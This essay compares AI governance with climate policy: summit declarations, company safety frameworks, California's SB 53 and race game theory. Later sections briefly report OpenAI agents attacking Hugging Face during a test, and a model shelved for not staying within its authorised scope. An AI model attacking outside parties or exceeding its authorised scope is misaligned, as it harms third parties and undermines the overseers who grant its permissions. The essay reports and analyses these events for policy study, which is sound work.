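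The opinion is not binding, but it has authority because it interprets law that already binds governments, including the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm. Customary law applies even to a country that leaves the climate treaties, as the United States has decided to do. On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly called on all states to comply with the opinion (Le Moli, 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*). Two days later, lawyers for Milieudefensie (2026) quoted it to the Dutch Supreme Court in the Shell case.

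There is no well-known example of a government refusing a licence because of the opinion. Britain approved Jackdaw fifteen months after it was issued, and the delay to Rosebank began earlier, with the Scottish ruling. Eco-Business' *World's highest court says countries are obliged to regulate fossil fuel emissions* points out that governments that refuse licences may also face claims from foreign investors. In 2022 arbitrators ordered Italy to pay a British oil company about €190 million for blocking an offshore field, though another panel annulled the award in 2025.

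### What the successful cases needed

| Condition | Where claimants had it | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| A law that judges can apply to the defendant | Dutch courts apply the human rights convention directly | In 2025 an Australian judge criticised past governments' targets as unscientific but found no duty of care |
| A figure that fits the defendant | The 25–40% range for rich countries | The Dutch appeal court told Shell to cut, but not by how much |
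| Science that both sides accept | The Dutch government endorsed the IPCC's findings | Judges would have had to choose between rival experts |
| A claimant with the right to sue | Dutch law lets foundations sue for the public | The European court heard the Swiss association but rejected four women's individual complaints |
| A government that obeys | The Netherlands closed a coal plant | The Swiss parliament declared that it had done enough |

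Most countries lack at least one of these. TRT World's *Climate crisis poses 'existential threat'* cites a count of nearly 3,000 climate cases in almost 60 countries by mid-2025. Well over half were in the United States, and very few anywhere have ended in an order to cut national emissions. The successful cases are mostly in Europe. The Netherlands produces about 0.3% of the world's emissions, so even full compliance with a Dutch order would do little directly to reduce the global total.

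Courts mostly cannot reach the largest producers. Russia has not been subject to the European Court of Human Rights since 2022, and judges in China and Saudi Arabia are not independent enough to order their governments to stop extracting. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States do not accept the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, so other states generally cannot sue them there without their consent. American courts are independent, but claimants lack a suitable law. According to *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026), a post on a website critical of Shell, the US Supreme Court is considering whether local governments in Colorado can seek compensation from ExxonMobil and Suncor under state law.

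These rulings could also change what governments are willing to sign. The Dutch delegates at Cancún had little reason to expect a Dutch judge to enforce the resolution nine years later. Negotiators now know this can happen, which gives them a reason to keep numbers out of future texts. There is no good evidence yet that they are doing so because of the courts. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, players promised less but delivered more when their own commitments were binding.

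## What AI declarations have promised and what has followed

A court would have little basis for enforcing an AI summit declaration. The Dutch Supreme Court could hold its government to a range of 25–40% for emissions cuts because delegates had put that range into summit texts, but governments have never put a numerical limit into an AI declaration. The AI record is also only three years old, which is long enough to show what governments and companies promised and, in some cases, whether they kept their promises, but too short to show whether the promises changed the course of the technology. A climate researcher would ask who chose the content of each promise, who checks whether it is kept, and what happened once it became hard to keep.

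### What governments have signed

| Summit | Who signed | Closest the signatories came to limiting dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Agreed to identify shared risks and build national policies around them |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks |
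| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund (by late May 2026) | Recognised the importance of security and "industry-led voluntary measures" |

The ministers at Seoul made the most specific promise, which was to develop shared risk thresholds for AI. A threshold is a point beyond which a model is too dangerous without extra protection, for example because it could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the agreement as a first, and governments meant to discuss proposals before the Paris summit. Shared thresholds would have given governments a common standard for measuring national policies, something like the 2°C limit for climate.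 But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi one contains any.

Governments did not agree in any of the four texts to limit the computing power used in training, to license models before release, or to let other countries inspect their developers. They also have nothing to report, so the AI summits have no equivalent of the Paris Agreement's registry and expert reviews. Just as that agreement leaves out fossil fuels, the two most recent AI texts mostly concern who gets to use AI and hardly address the development of more capable models.

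### Why Washington refused one text and signed the next

The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, is a broad document about access, sustainability and trust. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign. The United States warned that regulation could hold back innovation. Britain had nearly the opposite objection, that the statement was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. China signed, although it had not joined the Seoul Declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

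A year later, all three countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The full text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "governance". At the summit Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The US could still endorse the declaration because it contained no global governance provisions. In Paris, governments had at least reaffirmed a plan for a UN dialogue on AI governance.

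The number of endorsers rose after the event. Free Malaysia Today reported 86 endorsing countries when India released the text on 21 February 2026, a day late because India was still collecting signatures. Adding two international organisations gives the figure of 88 in other reports. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). By the end of May the ministry's list had 92 names.

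Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American signature as proof that the text was "AI-industry approved". That is plausible, but the US had other reasons to please India, the host. The two governments signed a bilateral AI declaration during the summit, and India joined a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains.

In Harstad's model, shallower pledges attract more members. The increase from 58 signatory countries in Paris to 90 in India, as the text lost content, fits that pattern. But two summits are a poor test, and the Paris statement was itself shallow. AI summits also differ from COPs in that the host does not need consensus. France published its statement without the United States, while India chose a text that nearly everyone could sign, although the procedure did not require it to.

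### The money announced at New Delhi

Companies were much more specific about spending. India's electronics minister said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the largest announcements came from Indian conglomerates. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani Group $100 billion by 2035. Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the developing world by 2030.

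These pledges are also voluntary and deserve the same scepticism as climate pledges. If Reliance and Adani spread their spending evenly over time, they would together spend a little over $50 billion in the first two years, about a quarter of the minister's figure. The rest would have to come from faster spending or from many smaller investors.

Spending by the largest American firms is easier to verify, since they report it to shareholders every quarter. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. That is 77% more than in 2025, and Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in the summer. The $725 billion is about 60% of what the IEA expects the world to invest in fossil fuels this year, though some of it is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

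The spending has grown fast through all four summits, which is evidence against the idea that the declarations slowed the race. It isn't evidence for or against the delay claim, for the same reason that rising emissions aren't. No one can calculate a production gap for AI, because governments have not agreed on how much computing power or capability would be too much.

### Company pledges without a reviewer

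The Seoul summit also produced company promises that resemble the Paris Agreement more closely than anything the governments signed. Sixteen companies joined at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (full text in AGORA, 2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how the company would keep its models below them. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep it below the thresholds.

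Each company therefore sets its own target, as states do under the Paris Agreement, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". But no secretariat collects the companies' frameworks and no expert teams examine them. The companies promised only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. The Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model does go further on paper than the Paris Agreement, which does not require any party to stop an activity.

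By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese signatories. The companies did slightly better than governments did with their first transparency reports under the Paris Agreement, which were legally required.

The pledge does not explain all 12 frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, which served as models for the commitments. The timing suggests that the pledge did influence the other nine. More than half of the known frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first ten days of February, as the deadline arrived. If, as Jacobs argues, the Paris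 cycle prompts governments to act, their actions should cluster around pledge dates in the same way.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the companies' 12 published frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit group, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All scored low. The researchers say this may be natural in such a young field, but they also found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept them.

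In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing safety details only weeks later. Google said it had honoured its commitments. The Seoul text requires "public transparency" but sets no date for it, so each side could defend its reading.

Better evidence exists on older promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public record on them. The average company earned about half the available points overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content. The scores covered only what companies disclosed, so a firm with good but secret security would have scored badly.

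The companies promised less in their next round, whereas a ratchet would have required them to promise more. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. Both measures are useful but require little of the companies. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that attendees discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome.

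### When keeping the promise became costly

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, with a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised roadmaps and risk reports instead, moving from a limit on its conduct towards disclosure.

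A promise to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, because the company is then most tempted to carry on. Anthropic's new policy removes the promise in that situation and keeps it when the company would lose little by pausing. The original promise lasted less than two and a half years, compared with about five years for BP's promise to cut its oil output.

A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals carry on, the danger barely falls, and the company that cared most about safety may lose its influence. This is the free-riding problem again, and an unconditional promise by a single firm was never likely to solve it. The Seoul text also lets companies revise their approach if they explain why in public, so Anthropic can say it followed the procedure. The new policy is harder to reconcile with the Seoul undertaking not to develop a model whose risks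 a company cannot keep below its thresholds.

Companies have sometimes held back to their own disadvantage. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after finding that its agents had probably attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. These decisions are some evidence against the strong claim that AI declarations have no effect, but OpenAI also had lawsuits, investigations and its reputation to think about. Nobody outside the company can say how much its written framework contributed.

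### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. The auditor is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, which had no reviewer. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". A few days later he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

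Trump had rejected new guardrails in mid-September, before the accord existed, so Congress might have passed nothing even without it. A critic could still argue that the voluntary accord displaced a law that part of the industry wanted, since Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three weeks before the signing. That argument will be stronger if politicians start citing the accord as a reason to vote against specific bills.

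After Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington said on 25 September, four days before the accord, that the US and China would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, and it is unclear what the talks have achieved. Such a channel could help in an emergency, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

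In November 2014, a year before the Paris climate summit, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced national targets together. The United States announced the 26–28% emissions cut it later pledged for Paris, and China said its emissions would peak around 2030. Each country chose its own target, and neither target was enforceable, but other governments could see what the two largest emitters intended. The 2026 announcement had no comparable numbers.

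Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's technology agency, called binding rules on AI essentially unachievable in the current political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). He expected national rules and company policies to spread across borders instead. The ITU launched a commission on AI in July 2026 with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia and Microsoft, but the American and Chinese governments are not on it. Other delegates in Geneva placed more hope in technical standards, which companies often follow to gain access to markets. Chinese institutions lead much of the work on these standards.

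### From company frameworks to law

The enabling claim is better supported in domestic law than in diplomacy. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly relies on the companies' frameworks, and California's legislators said so.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the act's findings, legislators wrote that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily as best practice, but that not all of them were reporting well enough, so reporting had to be mandatory. The voluntary practice became a legal duty about two years after the first company adopted it, much faster than anything comparable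 in climate policy.

The link to the summit is weaker, because the practice that legislators described began before Seoul. In February 2024, three months before the summit, a California senator had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would also have required safety protocols. The summit probably contributed by adding nine more companies, which made it easier to describe frameworks as normal in the industry.

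The sequence of the two bills also offers some support for the claim that voluntary commitments delay binding law. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which followed, lets each company write its own framework and requires the company to follow it. The voluntary frameworks may have made this softer option available. But Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people would use them, so the veto doesn't show that the frameworks displaced the stronger law.

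In Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment, players could avoid penalties by pledging very little. SB 53 may have a similar effect, because any company with a legal duty to follow its own framework now has a reason to promise less in it. The act lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after the act took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though there is no evidence that the act prompted the change.

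The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has a weaker connection to Seoul. Companies that sign its chapter on safety must write a framework that defines levels of risk, send it to the EU's AI Office, and hold back any model whose risks they judge unacceptable. Signing is optional, but the AI Act behind the code is binding, so Meta, which refused to sign, must still comply with the act by other means.

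EU ministers gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the Seoul commitments came out, so the act's legal duty cannot have come from them. The commitments may have had more influence on the details of the code. The act tells the code's drafters to take "international approaches" into account, and when they started work that autumn, the company frameworks were the obvious ones to consult. The code's requirements are much like those in the Seoul text, with oversight by a regulator added. The Seoul text therefore probably influenced the code, but the two would also look alike if both had drawn on Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier frameworks.

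Countries that hosted climate summits tended to pass more climate laws afterwards. The record of AI summit hosts is mixed. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and it came into force in January 2026 with safety duties for the largest models. But legislators had been working on AI bills for several years before the summit. In Britain, also a host, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but a government update on AI in September 2026 listed no such bill.

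### The AI pledge at the climate summit

Turkey and the ITU launched the voluntary *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* on the environmental effects of AI at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, where governments failed to adopt a cover decision. Signatories say they will work towards cleaner power for data centres, better measurement of AI's footprint, and help for developing countries that want to use AI against climate change. They also affirm that the pledge's objectives "create no new obligations".

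The design is a small-scale version of pledge and review. Each signatory chooses extra commitments from a list in an annex. Signatories are invited to take stock of their collective progress at each COP from 2027 to 2030, so nobody examines them individually, much as in the global stocktake under the Paris Agreement.

The ITU's dashboard showed 80 endorsers on 16 November, the day of the launch, according to *COP31／首份AI氣候承諾正式公布 台企觀望中、美中政府都缺席*, a report on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. Seven were governments: South Korea, Luxembourg, Colombia, Andorra, Sierra Leone, Somalia and Uganda. The United States, China and the EU had not signed. Neither had Turkey, which launched the pledge, or Australia, which led the summit's negotiations. The Korea Times' *COP31 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech* (2026) counted 90 endorsers and nine countries two days later. The pledge stays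 open until COP32 at the end of 2027.

Most signatories chose the easier commitments. Of the 73 non-government endorsers, 47 offered to train people in AI skills. Only 18 said they would disclose the environmental impact of their own AI, and seven offered funding.

Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign. An Alibaba Cloud executive said at the launch event that 73.6% of the electricity in the company's own data centres was already clean in the 2026 financial year. This is a small-scale example of the selection problem from the Kyoto studies. If Alibaba's emissions turn out better than its competitors' in 2030, the pledge will probably not be the reason.

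The American companies that stayed away have climate targets of their own. Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, Google and Meta aimed for net zero by the same year, and Amazon by 2040. But their indirect emissions rose by 155% on average between 2020 and 2023, according to *At COP30 in Brazil, Tech's Role in the Climate Crisis* (Martins, 2025). The companies' own 2025 reports use a broader measure, which includes suppliers and gives credit for clean power they buy. On that measure, Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% above their 2019 level, although it plans to halve them by 2030. Microsoft's were about 23% above their 2020 level.

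Amazon declined to comment on the Antalya pledge and instead pointed to its own new target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity, meaning the CO2 released per unit it uses, by 65% between 2019 and 2030. If Amazon met this target while its electricity use doubled over the same period, its emissions from electricity would fall by 30%, but if its use tripled, they would rise by 5%.

The targets have had some effect on what the companies buy. Google reported that emissions from powering its data centres fell by 12% in 2024 even though their electricity use rose by 27%, and attributed the fall largely to new clean-energy projects. Its total emissions still rose that year, mostly because of the suppliers that make its chips and build its data centres.

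## Where the climate precedent fits AI and where it fails

The Antalya pledge applied the Paris Agreement's design to one small aspect of the AI industry, its environmental footprint. Some writers want governments to apply that design to the most capable models as well. Others draw different lessons from the climate record, and a few think it is the wrong precedent for AI.

### What people want governments to copy

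In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad membership, as under Paris. She thinks the United States and China trust each other too little for that to be enough, so she would add testing, limits and verification from the nuclear treaties. Political bodies could impose consequences on governments that ignored their commitments. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) also takes a middle course, on the grounds that a binding treaty may be out of reach and that complete freedom to set one's own goals gets poor results.

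But nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement partly because it had no inspections or penalties, which is consistent with Harstad's model. Palacio's plan might work for the few states that build frontier models, but it would then look more like an arms treaty than the Paris Agreement.

Perlo points out that governments needed 21 COPs to reach the Paris Agreement, which he calls meagre. He wanted them to open talks on enforceable AI rules at the next summit and to have draft text ready in case severe risks became concrete. He argued that scientific uncertainty was no excuse, because governments at the first COP had rejected their existing efforts as inadequate years before the science was settled. Governments did not take his advice at the New Delhi summit.

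The climate record supports only part of this argument. Climate negotiators started early and had agreed on Kyoto's binding targets by the third COP, but they spent much of the next 18 years finding an arrangement that the United States would join. Browne (2025), in *The Paris Agreement’s weakness is also its strength*, blames Kyoto's failure in large part on its binding targets and penalties. An early start on AI would therefore help only if negotiators also had a way to keep the United States and China in the agreement. Still, Perlo's advice to prepare a draft seems sound whichever view of Kyoto is right, because drafting takes little effort.

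Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends nearly the opposite, that campaigners work over the long term to build organisations and form relationships with people in power. This strategy assumes that there is time, and it is closer to how climate limits came about in the Netherlands, where a foundation spent years in court.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, writing in Just Security, expects AI governance to fail for some of the same reasons as climate governance. Companies have taken over most of the research, governments worry that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere, and international bodies are bad at solving problems where each state wants the others to act. The more leverage people have over AI, the less interest they have in using it. The same is true of climate, where Pacific islands want limits and oil exporters can block them.

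Some later events count against Chesterman. California and the EU have considerable leverage over AI companies, and both have legislated. In September 2026, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported him. But a company can want everyone to slow down and still free ride, as the ten-country example showed.

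Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance, prefers the Montreal Protocol as a model. She would make specific capability benchmarks a legal condition for releasing an AI model and would penalize leaving an agreement, for instance through loss of market access. She concedes that benchmarks have been hard to set because the systems change so fast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes Montreal's success to clear scientific agreement, alternative technologies and financial help for developing countries, and AI has none of these yet. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, who advocates a treaty, cites Montreal to show that governments have done similar things before, but warns the audience not to conclude that an AI treaty would be routine.

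The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) compares AI governance today to climate policy before the EU launched its carbon market in 2005. Emissions covered by the market have since fallen by roughly 47%, though most of that fall probably had other causes, since Bayer and Aklin's estimate of the market's effect up to 2016 was far smaller. Still, the carbon market is a better model than the summits in one way, because regulators could tighten the cap after a weak start. An AI version would need something to cap, and computing power is harder to use for this than CO2. A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whoever emits it, but the same amount of computing power can train a harmless weather model or a dangerous one.

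### Few developers and a small supply of chips

Billions of people and firms emit CO2, but *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate, counts only a handful of frontier AI companies and perhaps a dozen or two states that matter. These small numbers make limits more likely, because even the three-member treaty in the ten-country example might cover most of frontier AI. They also make an agreement among two or three governments more important than a declaration with 90 signatories. This advantage may not last, because researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, whom the essay quotes, expect control over developers to become less feasible as their number grows.

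Developers also depend on advanced chips, which few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments require reports on data-centre use and approval before large training runs, with an international agency to monitor them. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would support this by controlling who can get the chips. The agreement is the nearest thing AI has to Montreal's trade ban, because a state outside it would lose access to chips it needs. Climate negotiators never had a comparable means of pressure, so the chip supply also makes limits on AI more likely.

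But the United States already uses export controls to keep advanced chips from China, and a chip agreement built on those controls could exclude the rival whose restraint matters most. A limit on computing power also would not stop progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that models would keep improving through better data and algorithms. Finished models are also files that can be copied. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that American export controls on encryption software probably slowed its spread but did not keep it from motivated users.

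### Speed, rivalry and military use

The worst climate risks lie decades away or more, but some experts expect catastrophic risks from AI within several years. An essay from Resources for the Future, a US environmental research institute, calls AI "climate change on steroids" for this reason. Summits are badly suited to that pace. The gaps between AI summits have grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, and the next will be about sixteen. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at around seven months, so China could overtake the US between two summits.

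AI develops so quickly that declarations are less likely to lead to limits in time. Twelve years passed between the Bali COP and the final Dutch ruling that drew on it. Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an AI agreement, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time. The Paris Agreement requires a year's notice. The fast pace does help regulators in one way, because companies replace their leading models within a year or two, while coal plants run for decades. A new rule would therefore reach most of the AI systems in use fairly quickly, though not models whose weights anyone can already download.

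Building a far more capable AI first might give a country a lasting advantage over its rivals, whereas burning extra coal brings slightly cheaper energy and a share of the damage. The blogger act65 (2025) compares the two with payoff tables in *Why AGI is not like climate change*. In the short run both are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Climate damage accumulates over many rounds until a stable climate is worth more to each country than cheating. The winner of a race for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) might keep its lead, and there might be no later rounds.

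This depends on the winner keeping control of what it builds. Suppose a government values joint restraint at 50, winning the race at 100 and losing control of the AI at −100, and that r is the risk of losing control. If its rival holds back, racing is worth:

100 × (1 − r) − 100 × r = 100 − 200r

That exceeds 50 only if r is below 25%. If the rival is already racing and holding back would not change the risk, racing always looks better, because a government that held back would have no chance of winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind, and with these invented numbers they would.

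*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, but only if governments believe that the risk is high and that their own racing adds to it. The prize for being first makes declarations less likely to work for AI than for climate, but persuasive evidence of danger could change AI politics faster than rising temperatures changed climate politics.

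*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models the choice as a game between firms. Safety advances at a fixed speed, and firms can develop AI faster. In one pattern, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. But a race among all firms is also an equilibrium, because no firm gains by slowing down alone. This holds even if safety improves almost as fast as firms can develop AI, so better safety research would not end the race by itself. If the pattern with pauses can also be stable, a declaration might help rivals settle on it, provided they believed each other.

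AI's military value makes it harder for governments to believe each other's promises. American senators objected to Kyoto because they feared economic competition from China, and with AI both governments also fear losing a war. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that making AI rules verifiable would be too politically damaging for either power. Secrecy hides how far each side has got, so a promise about AI is harder to check, and worth less, than one about power-station emissions. This makes declarations less likely to lead to limits, but they remain possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons and inspect each other's arsenals.

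*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) agrees that no country can slow down alone, but concludes that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI. The International Court of Justice has since taken a similar view of climate change, but no international court has ruled on such a duty for AI.

### Substitutes, scientific agreement and danger points

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had substitutes for CFCs within reach, and countries that want to burn less coal can now buy cheap solar panels. Nobody sells a safe replacement for a frontier model with the same abilities. *Notes from the other existential risk* adds that people claim AI could cure cancer, which nobody claimed about fossil fuels, so campaigners for AI restraint have a harder case to make.

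Jacobs's mechanism, in which early buyers make it cheaper for others to act, does not work for AI because there is no substitute to buy. Holding back on AI will probably mean giving up more over time, because each new model offers more. The best equivalent would be cheaper safeguards and tests, which would make it easier to meet a safety threshold without giving up the model. Companies can copy these from one another, but the effect is likely to be weaker than with solar power, which people would buy even if they did not care about the climate.

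Scientific agreement is also weaker on AI than on climate. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that no proper mechanism exists for reaching it, although 30 countries backed an international report on AI safety by 96 experts. The UN has since set up a scientific panel on AI, modelled partly on the IPCC. Writers on AI want to copy the IPCC more often than any other part of the climate regime. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* finds that most experts who compare the two fields suggest a similar body instead of a treaty, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also draws its climate lesson mainly from scientific assessment. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the idea in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* and doubts that the IPCC's assessments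 are as authoritative as claimed.

Weak scientific agreement on AI's risks makes limits on AI less likely, mostly because it makes lawsuits harder to win. Someone suing over AI today would have no figure comparable to the IPCC range that the Dutch judges relied on. Weak agreement may matter less in diplomacy. Governments agreed on Kyoto's targets when the science was less firm, and they still approved new oil fields after it became firmer.

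Dahlgren observes in *Is AI safety the new climate change?* that both debates also centre on a point of no return. Experiments suggest that groups cooperate to avoid a danger point if they know where it is and mostly fail if they don't. Climate has at least one agreed scale, temperature, on which to look for such points. AI has no equivalent, since governments have not produced the shared thresholds they promised at Seoul. Unknown danger points therefore make limits less likely, perhaps more so for AI than for climate.

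A threshold that governments simply choose would not fix this. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how people treated 1.5°C as a cliff edge, which the science never supported, and how campaigners had to rebuild their message after the 2024 temperature exceeded it. But the essay also credits the number with giving advocates something to hold governments to. Schwab's benchmarks might likewise give regulators and courts a standard, even if negotiators kept ignoring it.

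### Whether visible harm speeds up limits

Chesterman thought that the greatest flaw in comparing AI with nuclear energy was the lack of an AI disaster. Governments negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, while people were still feeling the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Yet the agency was not founded until 1957, twelve years after the bombings, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was not signed until 1968, by which time five countries had tested them. The Cuban missile crisis seems to have had a faster effect. The superpowers agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of it, after several years of unsuccessful talks.

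AI had a much smaller warning in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI first paused training, and Amodei then called for pacing. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The White House accord came eleven weeks after the attack.

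That response was quicker than the response to most climate disasters, but every step was voluntary. *Notes from the other existential risk* anticipated this. It uses the writer Roman Krznaric's idea that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system. Hurricane Sandy and the 2022 floods in Pakistan did not bring change in proportion to the problem. After the Hugging Face attack, people argued that it was only a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off, and news coverage moved to other topics. The essay concludes that AI has plenty of policy ideas but lacks a broad movement.

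The ozone treaty is a partial counterexample. Governments agreed on it two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, without a protest movement on the scale of the climate strikes and before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. Substitutes for CFCs were nearly ready, which suggests that a crisis prompts more action when the remedy is cheap.

The AI industry's appeals for restraint have a precedent in 2015, when BP, Shell and four other European oil companies publicly asked governments for carbon pricing. Governments did not agree on a global carbon price, and BP later abandoned its plan to cut output. The response to the Hugging Face attack has so far been similar to the response to climate disasters, but faster. Only a few months have passed, so it is too early to say whether laws will follow.

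### How much one precedent can justify

Writers on AI also draw on precedents other than climate, and these do not all suggest the same approach to governance. Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not climate. He thinks a nuclear-style regime would suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor. He takes genetic engineering as the model for AI that is dangerous but easy to get.

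The pause in genetic engineering research in the 1970s is a more favourable precedent for voluntary promises than the climate record. Scientists worried that combining DNA from different organisms could create dangerous microbes, so they asked laboratories worldwide to stop certain experiments, and the laboratories did. In 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the work, which the US government used in its own guidelines. But the scientists were not in an arms race, and the pause was short. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite public warnings and his own country's rules.

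The Biological Weapons Convention is less encouraging. It bans the weapons outright but has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them until defectors exposed the programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and concludes that any AI agreement will probably need verification. The United States rejected one method of checking compliance with the convention because it might reveal companies' proprietary information, and AI companies would have the same objection. The convention's record suggests that critics are wrong to think making declarations binding would be enough.

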